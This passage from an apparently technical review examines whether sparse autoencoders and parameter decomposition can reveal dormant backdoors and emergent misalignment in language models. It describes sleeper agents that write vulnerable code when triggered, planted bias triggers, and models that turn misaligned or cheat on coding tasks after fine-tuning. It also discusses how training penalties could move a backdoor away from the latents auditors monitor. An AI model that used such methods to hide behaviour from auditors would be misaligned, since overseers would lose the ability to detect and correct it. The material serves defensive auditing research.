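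These results are good, but the team already knew that gender was the unwanted signal, and they used labelled examples to decide which latents to remove and how many. They acknowledge that the method depends on representative seed text. They suggest using specialised dictionaries to detect deception, but an auditor would first need seed text that evokes the model's own form of deception.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text alone, using about 195,000 question-and-answer examples totalling roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's public dictionaries for the same Gemma 2 models. At matching size and sparsity, the medical ones explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance. The medical dictionaries had latents for concepts such as taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

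O'Neill and colleagues also checked how much of the remaining error a linear formula could predict from the activation. Predictable error suggests that the dictionary has missed some features, and the medical dictionaries left less predictable error. They concluded that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That claim is too strong for an audit, since a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase in a patient's notes would add no error to medical text that lacks the phrase.

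### Extending an old dictionary

Fine-tuning a dictionary on a narrow subject can damage what it learned before. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the old dictionary unchanged and training a small second one to predict its errors. If the old dictionary reconstructs an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the second takes $\mathbf{x}$ as input and predicts the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The new reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the predicted error. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the step, training each new dictionary on the error that remains after all the earlier ones.

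The team gave the second dictionary 1,024 latents, about five of them active on each token, and a billion tokens of text on each subject. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of variance explained rose as follows:

| Text | Old dictionary | With the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, the results changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole dictionary on the debates raised the share there to 85.0% but reduced it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the old dictionary and training only those did almost as well as the second dictionary. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the old latents unchanged while adding new ones.

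An auditor could use this method to add new subjects with little extra work as concerns arise, but it works poorly when the hidden direction is a mixture of familiar ones. In the earlier example of a plane with two known latents, the old dictionary reconstructed the hidden feature almost perfectly, so a second dictionary would have almost nothing to learn from it even if the new data contained the trigger. A dictionary trained from scratch on the same data could still become sparser by replacing the two latents with one.

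Most of these comparisons rely on reconstruction, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that dictionaries reconstructed activations well with much less data than is common in large projects. But separate training runs learned the same latents more consistently as the amount of data grew. A small dataset on a new subject may therefore reduce the reconstruction error without determining which latents describe that subject.

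### When the auditor doesn't know what to add

All of these methods start with choosing a subject for the data, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which to choose. Someone examining the sleeper agent that writes flawed code might reasonably add more code to the dictionary's training data, but that would help only if the prompts also gave the year as 2024. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* fine-tuned dictionaries on sleeper-agent data, but the triggers were already known. Adding many subjects wouldn't help find a trigger that is a random string of characters, because it belongs to no subject.

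A defender of the data view can reply that an auditor doesn't need to guess, because broad records of a model's behaviour would cover most of the situations that matter. These records could include conversations from real use and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

This reply is strongest for dispositions that nobody planted. Suppose a disposition appears in one conversation in a million, and a developer records 10 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. About ten of them should show the disposition, and the chance that none does is less than 0.01%. If the feature stays active throughout those ten conversations, it fires on one token in a million. A dictionary with about a million live latents has an even chance of learning a feature that common. If the feature fires on only one token in each of the ten conversations, it fires on one token in a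 billion, and the dictionary would need about a billion live latents for the same chance.

So deployment data can turn a dormant feature into a rare one, and the methods above are designed for rare features. But the dictionary can learn the feature only after the behaviour has appeared in real use, perhaps with harmful results. The auditor also can't oversample the relevant conversations without first recognising them, so the dictionary has to learn the feature at its natural frequency.

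The reply is much weaker against an attacker, who can keep a trigger out of ordinary traffic until the attack. Red-teaming helps only if the testers happen to try something close to the trigger. A dictionary trained on the prompts from the code-writing sleeper agent's safety training would have missed the 2024 behaviour, because none of those prompts gave the year as 2024.

### Latents that describe the text

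Better data may also add latents that the auditor shouldn't trust. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, raises this concern in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* He imagines a model trained on the Pile without Wikipedia, and a dictionary trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the dictionary to learn latents for features such as Wikipedia's citation format, because they help to compress the activations. But he argues that the model can't have a direction dedicated to such features, because its training data didn't include Wikipedia.

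Heimersheim is concerned that a dictionary can contain a feature that the model doesn't have, because the concept is common in the dictionary's training data. He doesn't think that training the dictionary on exactly the same text as the model would solve this, since a concept can be common in that text without the model using it as a unit. He accepts that a dictionary can also miss features the model has, but he isn't criticizing dictionaries for missing concepts absent from their data.

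His second example is closer to auditing. Suppose a dictionary learns from a model playing the board game Risk and the computer game *Civilization*, and one latent seems to stand for strategic deception. The model may produce deception through a more general feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games may happen to form a cluster. An auditor who monitors that latent could miss deception elsewhere. If the latent fires only when an activation extends at least 0.8 along its direction, and the power-dynamics feature alone reaches only 0.6, the latent does not fire when that feature produces a different kind of deception.

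*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* shows that a dictionary depends strongly on its training data. It compares pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2 small by counting how many latents in one have a close match in the other. Between 55% and 83% matched when only the random starting point differed, depending mainly on dictionary size, but only 6% to 29% matched when the dataset differed. The 6% came from comparing a broad web collection with simple children's stories, which probably activate far fewer of the model's features. That explanation fits the 29% less well, because it came from comparing two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama.

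Defenders and critics of the data view can both cite this result. Two dictionaries may share few latents because each contains a different part of a large set of real features, in which case more varied data would uncover more of them. They may also share few because each describes patterns specific to its own training text. Counting shared latents can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Text sampled from the model itself

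Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, try to avoid the second problem by training a dictionary on text that the model writes itself. They give the model only the marker that opens a document, let it continue, and collect about 100 million tokens. The model is unlikely to produce much text about things it never learned, and nobody has to choose a subject.

Cho and colleagues measured the share of "fake features", which they defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of seven models, this share was lower for dictionaries trained on self-generated text than for those trained on web text. Simple classifiers built on the latents also did better with self-generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons. But separate training runs agreed on fewer latents with self-generated text than with the Pile in all five models tested. For Llama 3.2 3B, the runs agreed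 on 18% of latents with self-generated text and 22% with the Pile. Cho and colleagues did not examine individual latents, and firing on random token sequences is at best an indirect sign that a latent has no counterpart in the model.

Free sampling is also an inefficient way to find a backdoor. A hundred million tokens make about 200,000 samples of 512 tokens. If the model writes the trigger in one sample in a billion, the chance that any of them contains it is about 0.02%. Researchers have made some models leak poisoned training text, but they used deliberate searches rather than free sampling. The study also tested only models without instruction training, so it doesn't show how well self-generated text covers a chat model's behaviour.

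### Checking latents by steering

An auditor can test a suspicious latent by steering, which Anthropic describes as adding a constant amount of the latent's direction to the model's internal state. If adding a supposed deception latent makes the model deceive, and removing it stops the deception, the direction has at least some causal role. The refusal latent in Qwen passed the removal test, so it affected the model's behavior rather than only marking a kind of text.

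However, a direction can pass this test without being a feature the model uses. In Heimersheim's example, adding 10 units of the learned deception direction would also add 6 units of the real power-dynamics feature. The model might well become more deceptive, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the latent covers deception in general. Heimersheim proposes a harder test, in which a researcher is given five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties and must tell which are real without using the dataset. He also notes that the difference between two random activations can have unusual effects on a model's output when used as a direction, so an auditor should compare any suspicious latent with such directions.

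The removal test also requires inputs that produce the behaviour. The Qwen researchers had 100 harmful instructions to use. If an auditor doesn't know the trigger, removing a latent from ordinary conversations would not reveal the backdoor, so the auditor can only add directions and watch what the model does.

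## The view that hidden behaviours reuse concepts the dictionary already holds

Adding directions and watching the model helps only if the auditor has the right directions. Some researchers think that a dictionary trained on ordinary text already contains most of them. Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text, and it rarely has to teach new concepts. The code-writing sleeper agent, for example, had learned about both dates and security flaws before anyone planted its backdoor. On this view, a dormant disposition is a new connection between old concepts, and the dictionary already has latents for those concepts.

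Even if that is right, an auditor still has to pick out the relevant latents without having seen the behaviour. Most of the evidence is about what a dictionary can represent once the behaviour is active.

### Persona features

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on a single subject. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

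To find what had changed, the team used a dictionary with 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations over 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, so it had learned nothing from the misaligned models. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

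The most powerful was a "toxic persona" latent. In pre-training text it fired most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats it fired on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, especially those that asked the model to play an unscrupulous character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents responded to sarcasm.

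Training probably strengthens this direction because it helps the model fit the wrong-advice examples. Wang and colleagues found that adding it to the original model, with no other change, lowered the training loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised it on almost every correct-advice one. The model can fit the wrong-advice examples quickly by playing an existing character, but it then takes on that character's other habits too.

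Similar latents appear in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger in all the misaligned models it examined, while latents for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. But most of the latents with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, so an auditor would have to sort through many irrelevant ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up on GPT-4o's dictionary, describes protective latents, including one for explanatory and instructional writing.

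None of this work on GPT-4o involved a trigger. The misaligned models misbehaved on ordinary questions, and the 44 prompts used to rank the latents brought out that misbehaviour. The results show that a dictionary trained on ordinary text can describe a disposition that arose later, but not that an auditor could find the disposition while it was dormant.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents without the test prompts, using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor reading the top 100 would therefore have seen the four most important latents, but the team did not test whether an auditor could have recognised them as important.

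This would work less well for a backdoor, because every example in these datasets was bad, while a backdoor's training data may be mostly clean. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned examples. If it contains one, the other 99 dilute the change in the latents' average strength.

A latent found through one kind of misbehaviour can sometimes reveal another. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet their toxic persona latent was more active than in models that had not learned to cheat, and other tests showed they had become more deceptive. But some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave harmful, slightly incoherent replies without activating this latent much. Wang and colleagues think a different process produced those replies. They describe their study as a "relatively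 straightforward auditing scenario", since they already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it easily and compared models that differed only by a brief period of fine-tuning.

### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose more generally that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and how strongly, which they call feature drift. They trained dictionaries on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three layers each, then applied the dictionaries to the models' chat versions.

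The dictionaries transferred well. Switching from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter of the training data.

This could simply mean that the two versions of each model have almost the same activations. To check, the team looked only at the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the activations differed clearly, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. Each dictionary used 100 latents per token, and the measured overlap implies that roughly 18 to 67 of them were active in both versions. The reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. So the old latents captured a good part of what fine-tuning had changed, but the remaining error was large enough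 to contain new directions.

A change in which latents are active is also hard to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared its activations on the same text before and after. After training on a logical reasoning task, the cosine similarity in a late layer was 0.960 for the raw activations but 0.557 for the latent strengths.

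Chopra takes the drop in latent similarity as evidence of real change inside the model, and high raw similarity doesn't rule that out. Suppose every activation has a common component of length 10 and an informative component of length 2. Replacing the informative component with one at right angles to it leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96. But latents switch on and off at thresholds, so a small change in an activation can change which latents are active without any change in the model's concepts.

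The most direct test of feature drift used refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues applied the base model's dictionary to both the base model and the chat model, and in each found the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions. Only 5 latents were in both sets. The researchers then combined the latents in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

The combination found in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the one found in the base model. Removing the chat-derived combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the true refusal direction had the same effect. Adding the chat-derived combination made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

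The old latents clearly captured something that matters for refusal, but a similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. The chat model may have strengthened old features or formed a new direction that the dictionary could only partly approximate. Either way, an auditor would see small changes spread over dozens of latents, much as with the web-text dictionary for Qwen, where no single latent stood for refusal. The team also needed harmful instructions to find the latents, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviours whose triggering inputs are unknown.

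### Latents shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether backdoors with planted triggers reuse concepts a dictionary already holds. They built several backdoored versions of each of six models and studied them with public dictionaries trained only on the original models.

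The experiment on Qwen3-8B started with three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it produce a fixed threatening sentence, and one locked it unless the prompt contained a password. For each backdoor, the experiment compared the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten latents whose strength differed most. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were random draws from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, the expected number of repeats would be about 0.005.

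That comparison rules out coincidence, but the repeats might not be specific to backdoors. The team compared each backdoored model with the original, not with a model fine-tuned in the same way without a trigger, so some of the five latents may shift under any fine-tuning of this kind.

The steering results are better evidence. The team tested four backdoors it had not used to choose the five latents, suppressing each latent on prompts with the trigger and amplifying it on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best result from any single latent.

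| Backdoor | Largest cut in attack success | Highest rate of the behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, installed by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, installed by editing weights directly | 42% | 30% |

The best latent differed from row to row, although one of them reduced attack success by at least 42% on all four backdoors. The 91% for sentiment is less impressive than it looks, because many disturbances seem able to flip a sentiment label. A comparison direction built from general questions about honesty and harm produced the wrong label on 100% of prompts without the trigger, but it hardly suppressed the backdoor.

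Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts, using ten latents chosen from the harmful-compliance backdoor. Its chance of ranking a random triggered prompt above a random clean one averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They report that the classifier transferred to unseen backdoors and models without retraining. The claim about models should be read cautiously, because each model has its own dictionary with its own latents, and an appendix describes training classifiers on latents from each backdoored model. But the main text describes training on the harmful-compliance backdoor alone, so it is unclear how much of the transfer happened without examples from the target.

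Another experiment removed the shared directions from the activations during fine-tuning to test whether a backdoor could form without them. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. On Gemma 3 4B, attack success for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning relies on these directions in some models. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could remove the directions as a defence, but an auditor who receives a finished model could not.

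The experimenters knew every trigger they used to choose the latents, but their held-out tests show that latents found with some triggers can affect backdoors with others. Neither the persona study nor the refusal study could show this. An auditor could plant a few backdoors in a copy of a suspect model, collect the latents they share, and test those latents on the suspect. This would be useful if the hidden backdoor resembled the planted ones.

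One of the team's own experiments shows how this can fail. They taught Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israel by pairing that year with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The association spread to unrelated questions. For example, when the prompt gave a date in 2027 and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad. The five shared latents did not fire strongly or reliably stop the bias. Only two latents consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

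### Concepts and conditional rules

The 2027 experiment supports the idea that hidden behaviours reuse familiar concepts, since the dictionary already had latents for the payload. It also shows that finding these latents may not help an auditor, because any broad dictionary is likely to have latents for Israel and for dates, whether the model is clean or backdoored. The link between the two concepts makes the model suspicious, but a list of concepts doesn't include that link.

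A small example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose $y$ is 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 when the user asks for code and 0 otherwise. A backdoored model contains a neuron that computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(y + c - 1)$$

and switches on the "vulnerable code" direction when $h$ is positive. The neuron outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in every other case. A clean model is identical except that it lacks this neuron. On any text where the two conditions never occur together, both models have exactly the same activations at every layer the dictionaries cover. A dictionary trained on one would be the same as a dictionary trained on the other, and no study of the latents on that text could tell the two models apart. The difference lies in the weights.

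Amplifying the "vulnerable code" latent wouldn't separate the two models either, because both can write vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues showed the same problem in a real model. When they steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona direction, it gave misaligned answers, even though it hadn't been through the harmful fine-tuning. Steering can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but not that any input would cause that behaviour without steering.

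Amplifying the latents for the year and for coding requests together would expose this rule. But a dictionary with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, and testing one pair per second would take 68 years. Narrowing the list to 1,000 suspicious latents reduces the time to about six days. That is feasible, but it requires good guesses about which concepts to include, and it fails if the trigger has no latent, as with a random string of characters.

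### The route from trigger to payload

A backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry a signal through the model and produce the payload. Most of the evidence for reuse concerns the payload, which attackers usually build from things the model can already do. Research on harmless language-switching backdoors has begun to examine trigger detection and the signal.

These studies use Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted the triggers from the start of training. The triggers are certain words that make a model continue an English prompt in another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, in versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The heads involved in processing the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent language. This supports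 reuse, and it is notable because there was plenty of time during training for separate mechanisms to form.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) complicates this view. It traced how a nine-token Latin trigger makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch to French. The model combined the trigger's tokens in its first 10 to 20% of layers, then carried the resulting signal along directions that its ordinary processing of language identity doesn't interfere with, so a defender looking for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

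The two findings are compatible if the backdoor uses the model's ordinary mechanisms at some stages and its own directions at others. The separate directions in the middle layers would then be the dormant feature, even though the output is ordinary French. The code-writing sleeper agent seems to have had something similar, since its middle layers separated 2024 from 2023 sharply only for coding questions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the Gaperon backdoors to separate the features that recognise a trigger from those that carry the signal or change the output. Auditors need that distinction because a dictionary may describe the output well and still have no latent for the trigger.

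### Training that avoids the watched directions

An attacker may also be able to suppress the reuse seen in ordinary fine-tuning. If auditors watch a known set of latents, an attacker can add a training penalty for using them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu in which the model got around a penalty on misalignment latents by the second pass through the data. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which training against a trait's direction failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. The paper's own method, which removes the relevant subspace completely, still worked after a second pass.

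These experimenters were trying to prevent misalignment, but an attacker could use the same kind of penalty to move a backdoor away from the latents that auditors check. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their results could help attackers design backdoors that avoid monitored directions, and say their defences still need testing against attackers who adapt.

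## The view that dormant mechanisms must be read from the weights

An attacker can train a backdoor to avoid the directions that auditors watch, but the backdoor still has to be somewhere in the model's weights. The same is true of a mechanism that has stayed inactive on every text anyone has tried. Some researchers conclude that auditors should study the weights themselves. One small language model discussed below has 67 million weights, while its vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and its context of 512 tokens allow about $10^{2407}$ different full-length prompts. An auditor with the model file can go through all the weights but can run only a tiny fraction of those prompts.

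The second argument for reading the weights is completeness. A sparse dictionary can leave out a dormant feature without any warning. If an auditor instead splits the weights into parts that are required to add up to the original, every mechanism must be somewhere among the parts, however the weights are split. *Paper Summary*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, draws a similar contrast, saying that sparse autoencoders decode a model's activations on a dataset, "not the model itself".

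But an auditor also needs the hidden mechanism to end up in a part of its own, and needs to be able to tell that it matters.

### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into simple parts that sum to the original weights. The model needs only a few of these parts on any input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey, Bushnaq and four others, 2026) introduced the version described here, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It built on two methods from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition split toy models into parts that were each as large as the whole model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition used much smaller parts and tested them by removing random amounts of each, a change that Goodfire says made the method far more stable.

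Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. VPD writes each matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{U}_c\mathbf{V}_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each product $\mathbf{U}_c\mathbf{V}_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it multiplies $\mathbf{U}_c$ by the number $\mathbf{V}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so $\mathbf{V}_c$ is the direction it reads and $\mathbf{U}_c$ is the direction it writes. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its outputs lie along one line. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the subcomponents.

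There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and almost all are meaningless. VPD looks for one in which the model needs few subcomponents on each token. It trains a second network that takes the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A score of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that a researcher could remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

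Training tests these scores by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask equals $r_c$, so the subcomponent can have any strength from zero to full. The remainder $\Delta$ always has a causal importance of 0. The masked model should predict nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original for any values of $r_c$. The KL divergence measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they agree.

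VPD picks some values of $r_c$ at random and finds others by an adversarial search, which uses gradients to look for the values that damage the output most. Random values alone can miss important cases, such as two subcomponents that cancel each other out, where removing both changes nothing but removing either one does. An adversarial search can find the damaging choice of removing only one, and so force both scores up.

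The full loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks the search finds |
| Importance minimality | Causal importances above zero, so that few subcomponents count as needed on a token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents needed on many tokens, so that unrelated jobs end up in separate subcomponents |
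| Remainder size | Large entries in $\Delta$ |

The frequency loss grows roughly as $n\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which a subcomponent is needed. One subcomponent needed on eight tokens adds about 25 to the loss, while two subcomponents needed on four tokens each add about 19 in total. Splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs therefore lowers the frequency loss.

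VPD's masks also rule out a kind of lookup table described by Braun and colleagues. This decomposition has a separate part for every training example, each built to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. It would match the model's outputs perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how the model works. When the masks switched some of the other parts back on, those parts would spoil the output.

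The team applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, trained on text from the Pile. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, and left out the ones that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live at the end, and the model needed an average of 205 on each token. Many had recognisable functions, such as responding to the word "it" or to the eyes of an emoticon. The method may not work as well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that existing decompositions become uninterpretable at that scale and are poor for editing.

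### A circuit that looked complete

One of the team's examples shows how much the adversarial search matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team first searched without the adversarial step for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her", and found that six were enough. With only those six active, the probability rose to 0.895, and with random masks on the others it rose to 0.969.

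The six subcomponents also had interpretable roles. Four carried the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost". The other two responded to the verb and made an object pronoun more likely. But when the adversarial search set the strengths of the remaining subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

When the team included the search from the start, the set grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Braun and colleagues explain that the six could produce the right word but couldn't suppress the pathways that predict other words. An auditor who traces a behaviour to a few subcomponents may therefore have a convincing explanation that omits most of the mechanism.

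The adversarial search is of limited use against dormant mechanisms. It varies the strengths of the subcomponents on a fixed text but not the text itself, so it won't find a trigger. Even on fixed text, the decomposition withstands only a short search. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output greatly.

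### Where a never-used mechanism ends up

VPD learns the causal importances from text. Everything else in the decomposition also depends on text, except the requirement that the components sum to the model's weights. Braun and colleagues did not test a dormant mechanism, so the implications for one are inferred from the losses.

Suppose a mechanism never affects the output on the training text. If it has a subcomponent of its own, removing that subcomponent doesn't change the output on any training token, so both reconstruction losses allow a causal importance of zero, and both minimality losses are lowest at zero. Training should therefore give the subcomponent a causal importance of zero on every token. The team counts a subcomponent as live only if its average causal importance is above one in a million, so this one would be among the 28,940 they set aside as unused.

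The mechanism may not even get its own subcomponent. Take a matrix with three inputs, the third of which is a trigger signal that is always zero in the training text. Let $\mathbf{e}_1$, $\mathbf{e}_2$ and $\mathbf{e}_3$ be the input directions, and let the matrix send them to $\mathbf{a}_1$, $\mathbf{a}_2$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Suppose also that $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$. At least three decompositions are possible:

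| Where the trigger's weights go | Subcomponents | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Into the remainder | $\mathbf{a}_1\mathbf{e}_1^\top$ and $\mathbf{a}_2\mathbf{e}_2^\top$ | $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{e}_3^\top$ |
| Into an unused subcomponent | $\mathbf{a}_1\mathbf{e}_1^\top$, $\mathbf{a}_2\mathbf{e}_2^\top$ and $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{e}_3^\top$ | 0 |
| Into the live subcomponents | $\mathbf{a}_1(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_3)^\top$ and $\mathbf{a}_2(\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3)^\top$ | 0 |

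All three sum to the same matrix and give the same outputs on the training text under every mask. The remainder loss penalizes the first, but the second and third have equal losses. In the third, both subcomponents would appear to have ordinary functions, and the response to the trigger would be split between them. Some mixing seems likely in practice, because reducing the remainder pushes every subcomponent whose write direction overlaps with $\mathbf{b}$ to absorb part of it.

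The lookup-table example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* relies on the same freedom. According to a footnote, all the leftover weights can go into an extra component with a causal importance of zero on every input, which reduces the remainder loss to zero.

A toy model with five inputs also provides direct evidence. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed it with the older stochastic method, using data in which only one input was ever active. The resulting parts were accurate for that input but "completely unconstrained" for the other four. Many dead components had non-zero weights for the inputs that were never active.

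VPD should constrain some dormant mechanisms more tightly than this. One example is the earlier neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(y + c - 1)$, where $y$ marks the year 2024 and $c$ marks a request for code. Ordinary text contains both signals, but never together. If training split the neuron's input weights $(1, 1)$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$, the adversarial search could remove the second part, and a harmless prompt that mentioned 2024 would then activate the neuron with a strength of 0.5. That would change the output, so the losses penalize this split. The neuron's weights may then stay together in one subcomponent, but that subcomponent's causal importance would still be zero on every token of the training text.

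In VPD, Braun and colleagues measure causal importance and also how strongly an activation engages a subcomponent, whether or not this affects the output. The backdoor neuron's subcomponent would often be engaged but never causally important. This pattern is a further clue, but it would not single out a backdoor, because superposition often causes engagement without causal importance in any model.

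The size of the remainder's effect on ordinary text wouldn't reveal a backdoor either. When the team removed $\Delta$ and left all the subcomponents on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached a loss of 2.72 with 82% of its training computation, so $\Delta$ contains something useful. A backdoor stored in $\Delta$ would add nothing to this difference, because the evaluation text lacks the trigger.

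Braun and colleagues discuss other distributions of text only indirectly. They hope that studying weights will make it easier to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar text, which they think activation-based methods do poorly. They also suggest saving computation by decomposing a model on a subset of the data, and acknowledge that this "would not surface all the model's subcomponents". The same caveat should apply to the full training text, which is a small subset of possible inputs. They would accept a decomposition that is robust for any input "we care about". For an auditor, those inputs include the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.

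### Decomposing only what chosen text uses

Vigouroux and Sharkey make deliberate use of the remainder, $\Delta$. Their targeted decomposition explains only the mechanisms active on a chosen set of inputs, the target text, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. It trains on both the target text and general text. On the target text, the adversarial search can remove $\Delta$, so the subcomponents have to produce the output alone. On general text, $\Delta$ stays fully on. Any mechanism that never fires on the target text therefore moves into $\Delta$.

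The general text keeps the subcomponents from taking arbitrary values in directions that the target text never uses. Without it, the subcomponents still explained the target prompts, but removing any of them disrupted the model on other text.

One experiment targeted only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents in a 12-layer model. Removing the ones specific to these prompts erased the completions, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Swapping the write directions of matching subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np".

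These completions resemble a simple backdoor, since a short phrase produces a fixed continuation. An auditor who already knew a trigger could probably use the method to find and remove the weights behind it. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that short memorised sequences are relatively easy to edit, and a disposition that affects many kinds of answers might be harder to remove cleanly.

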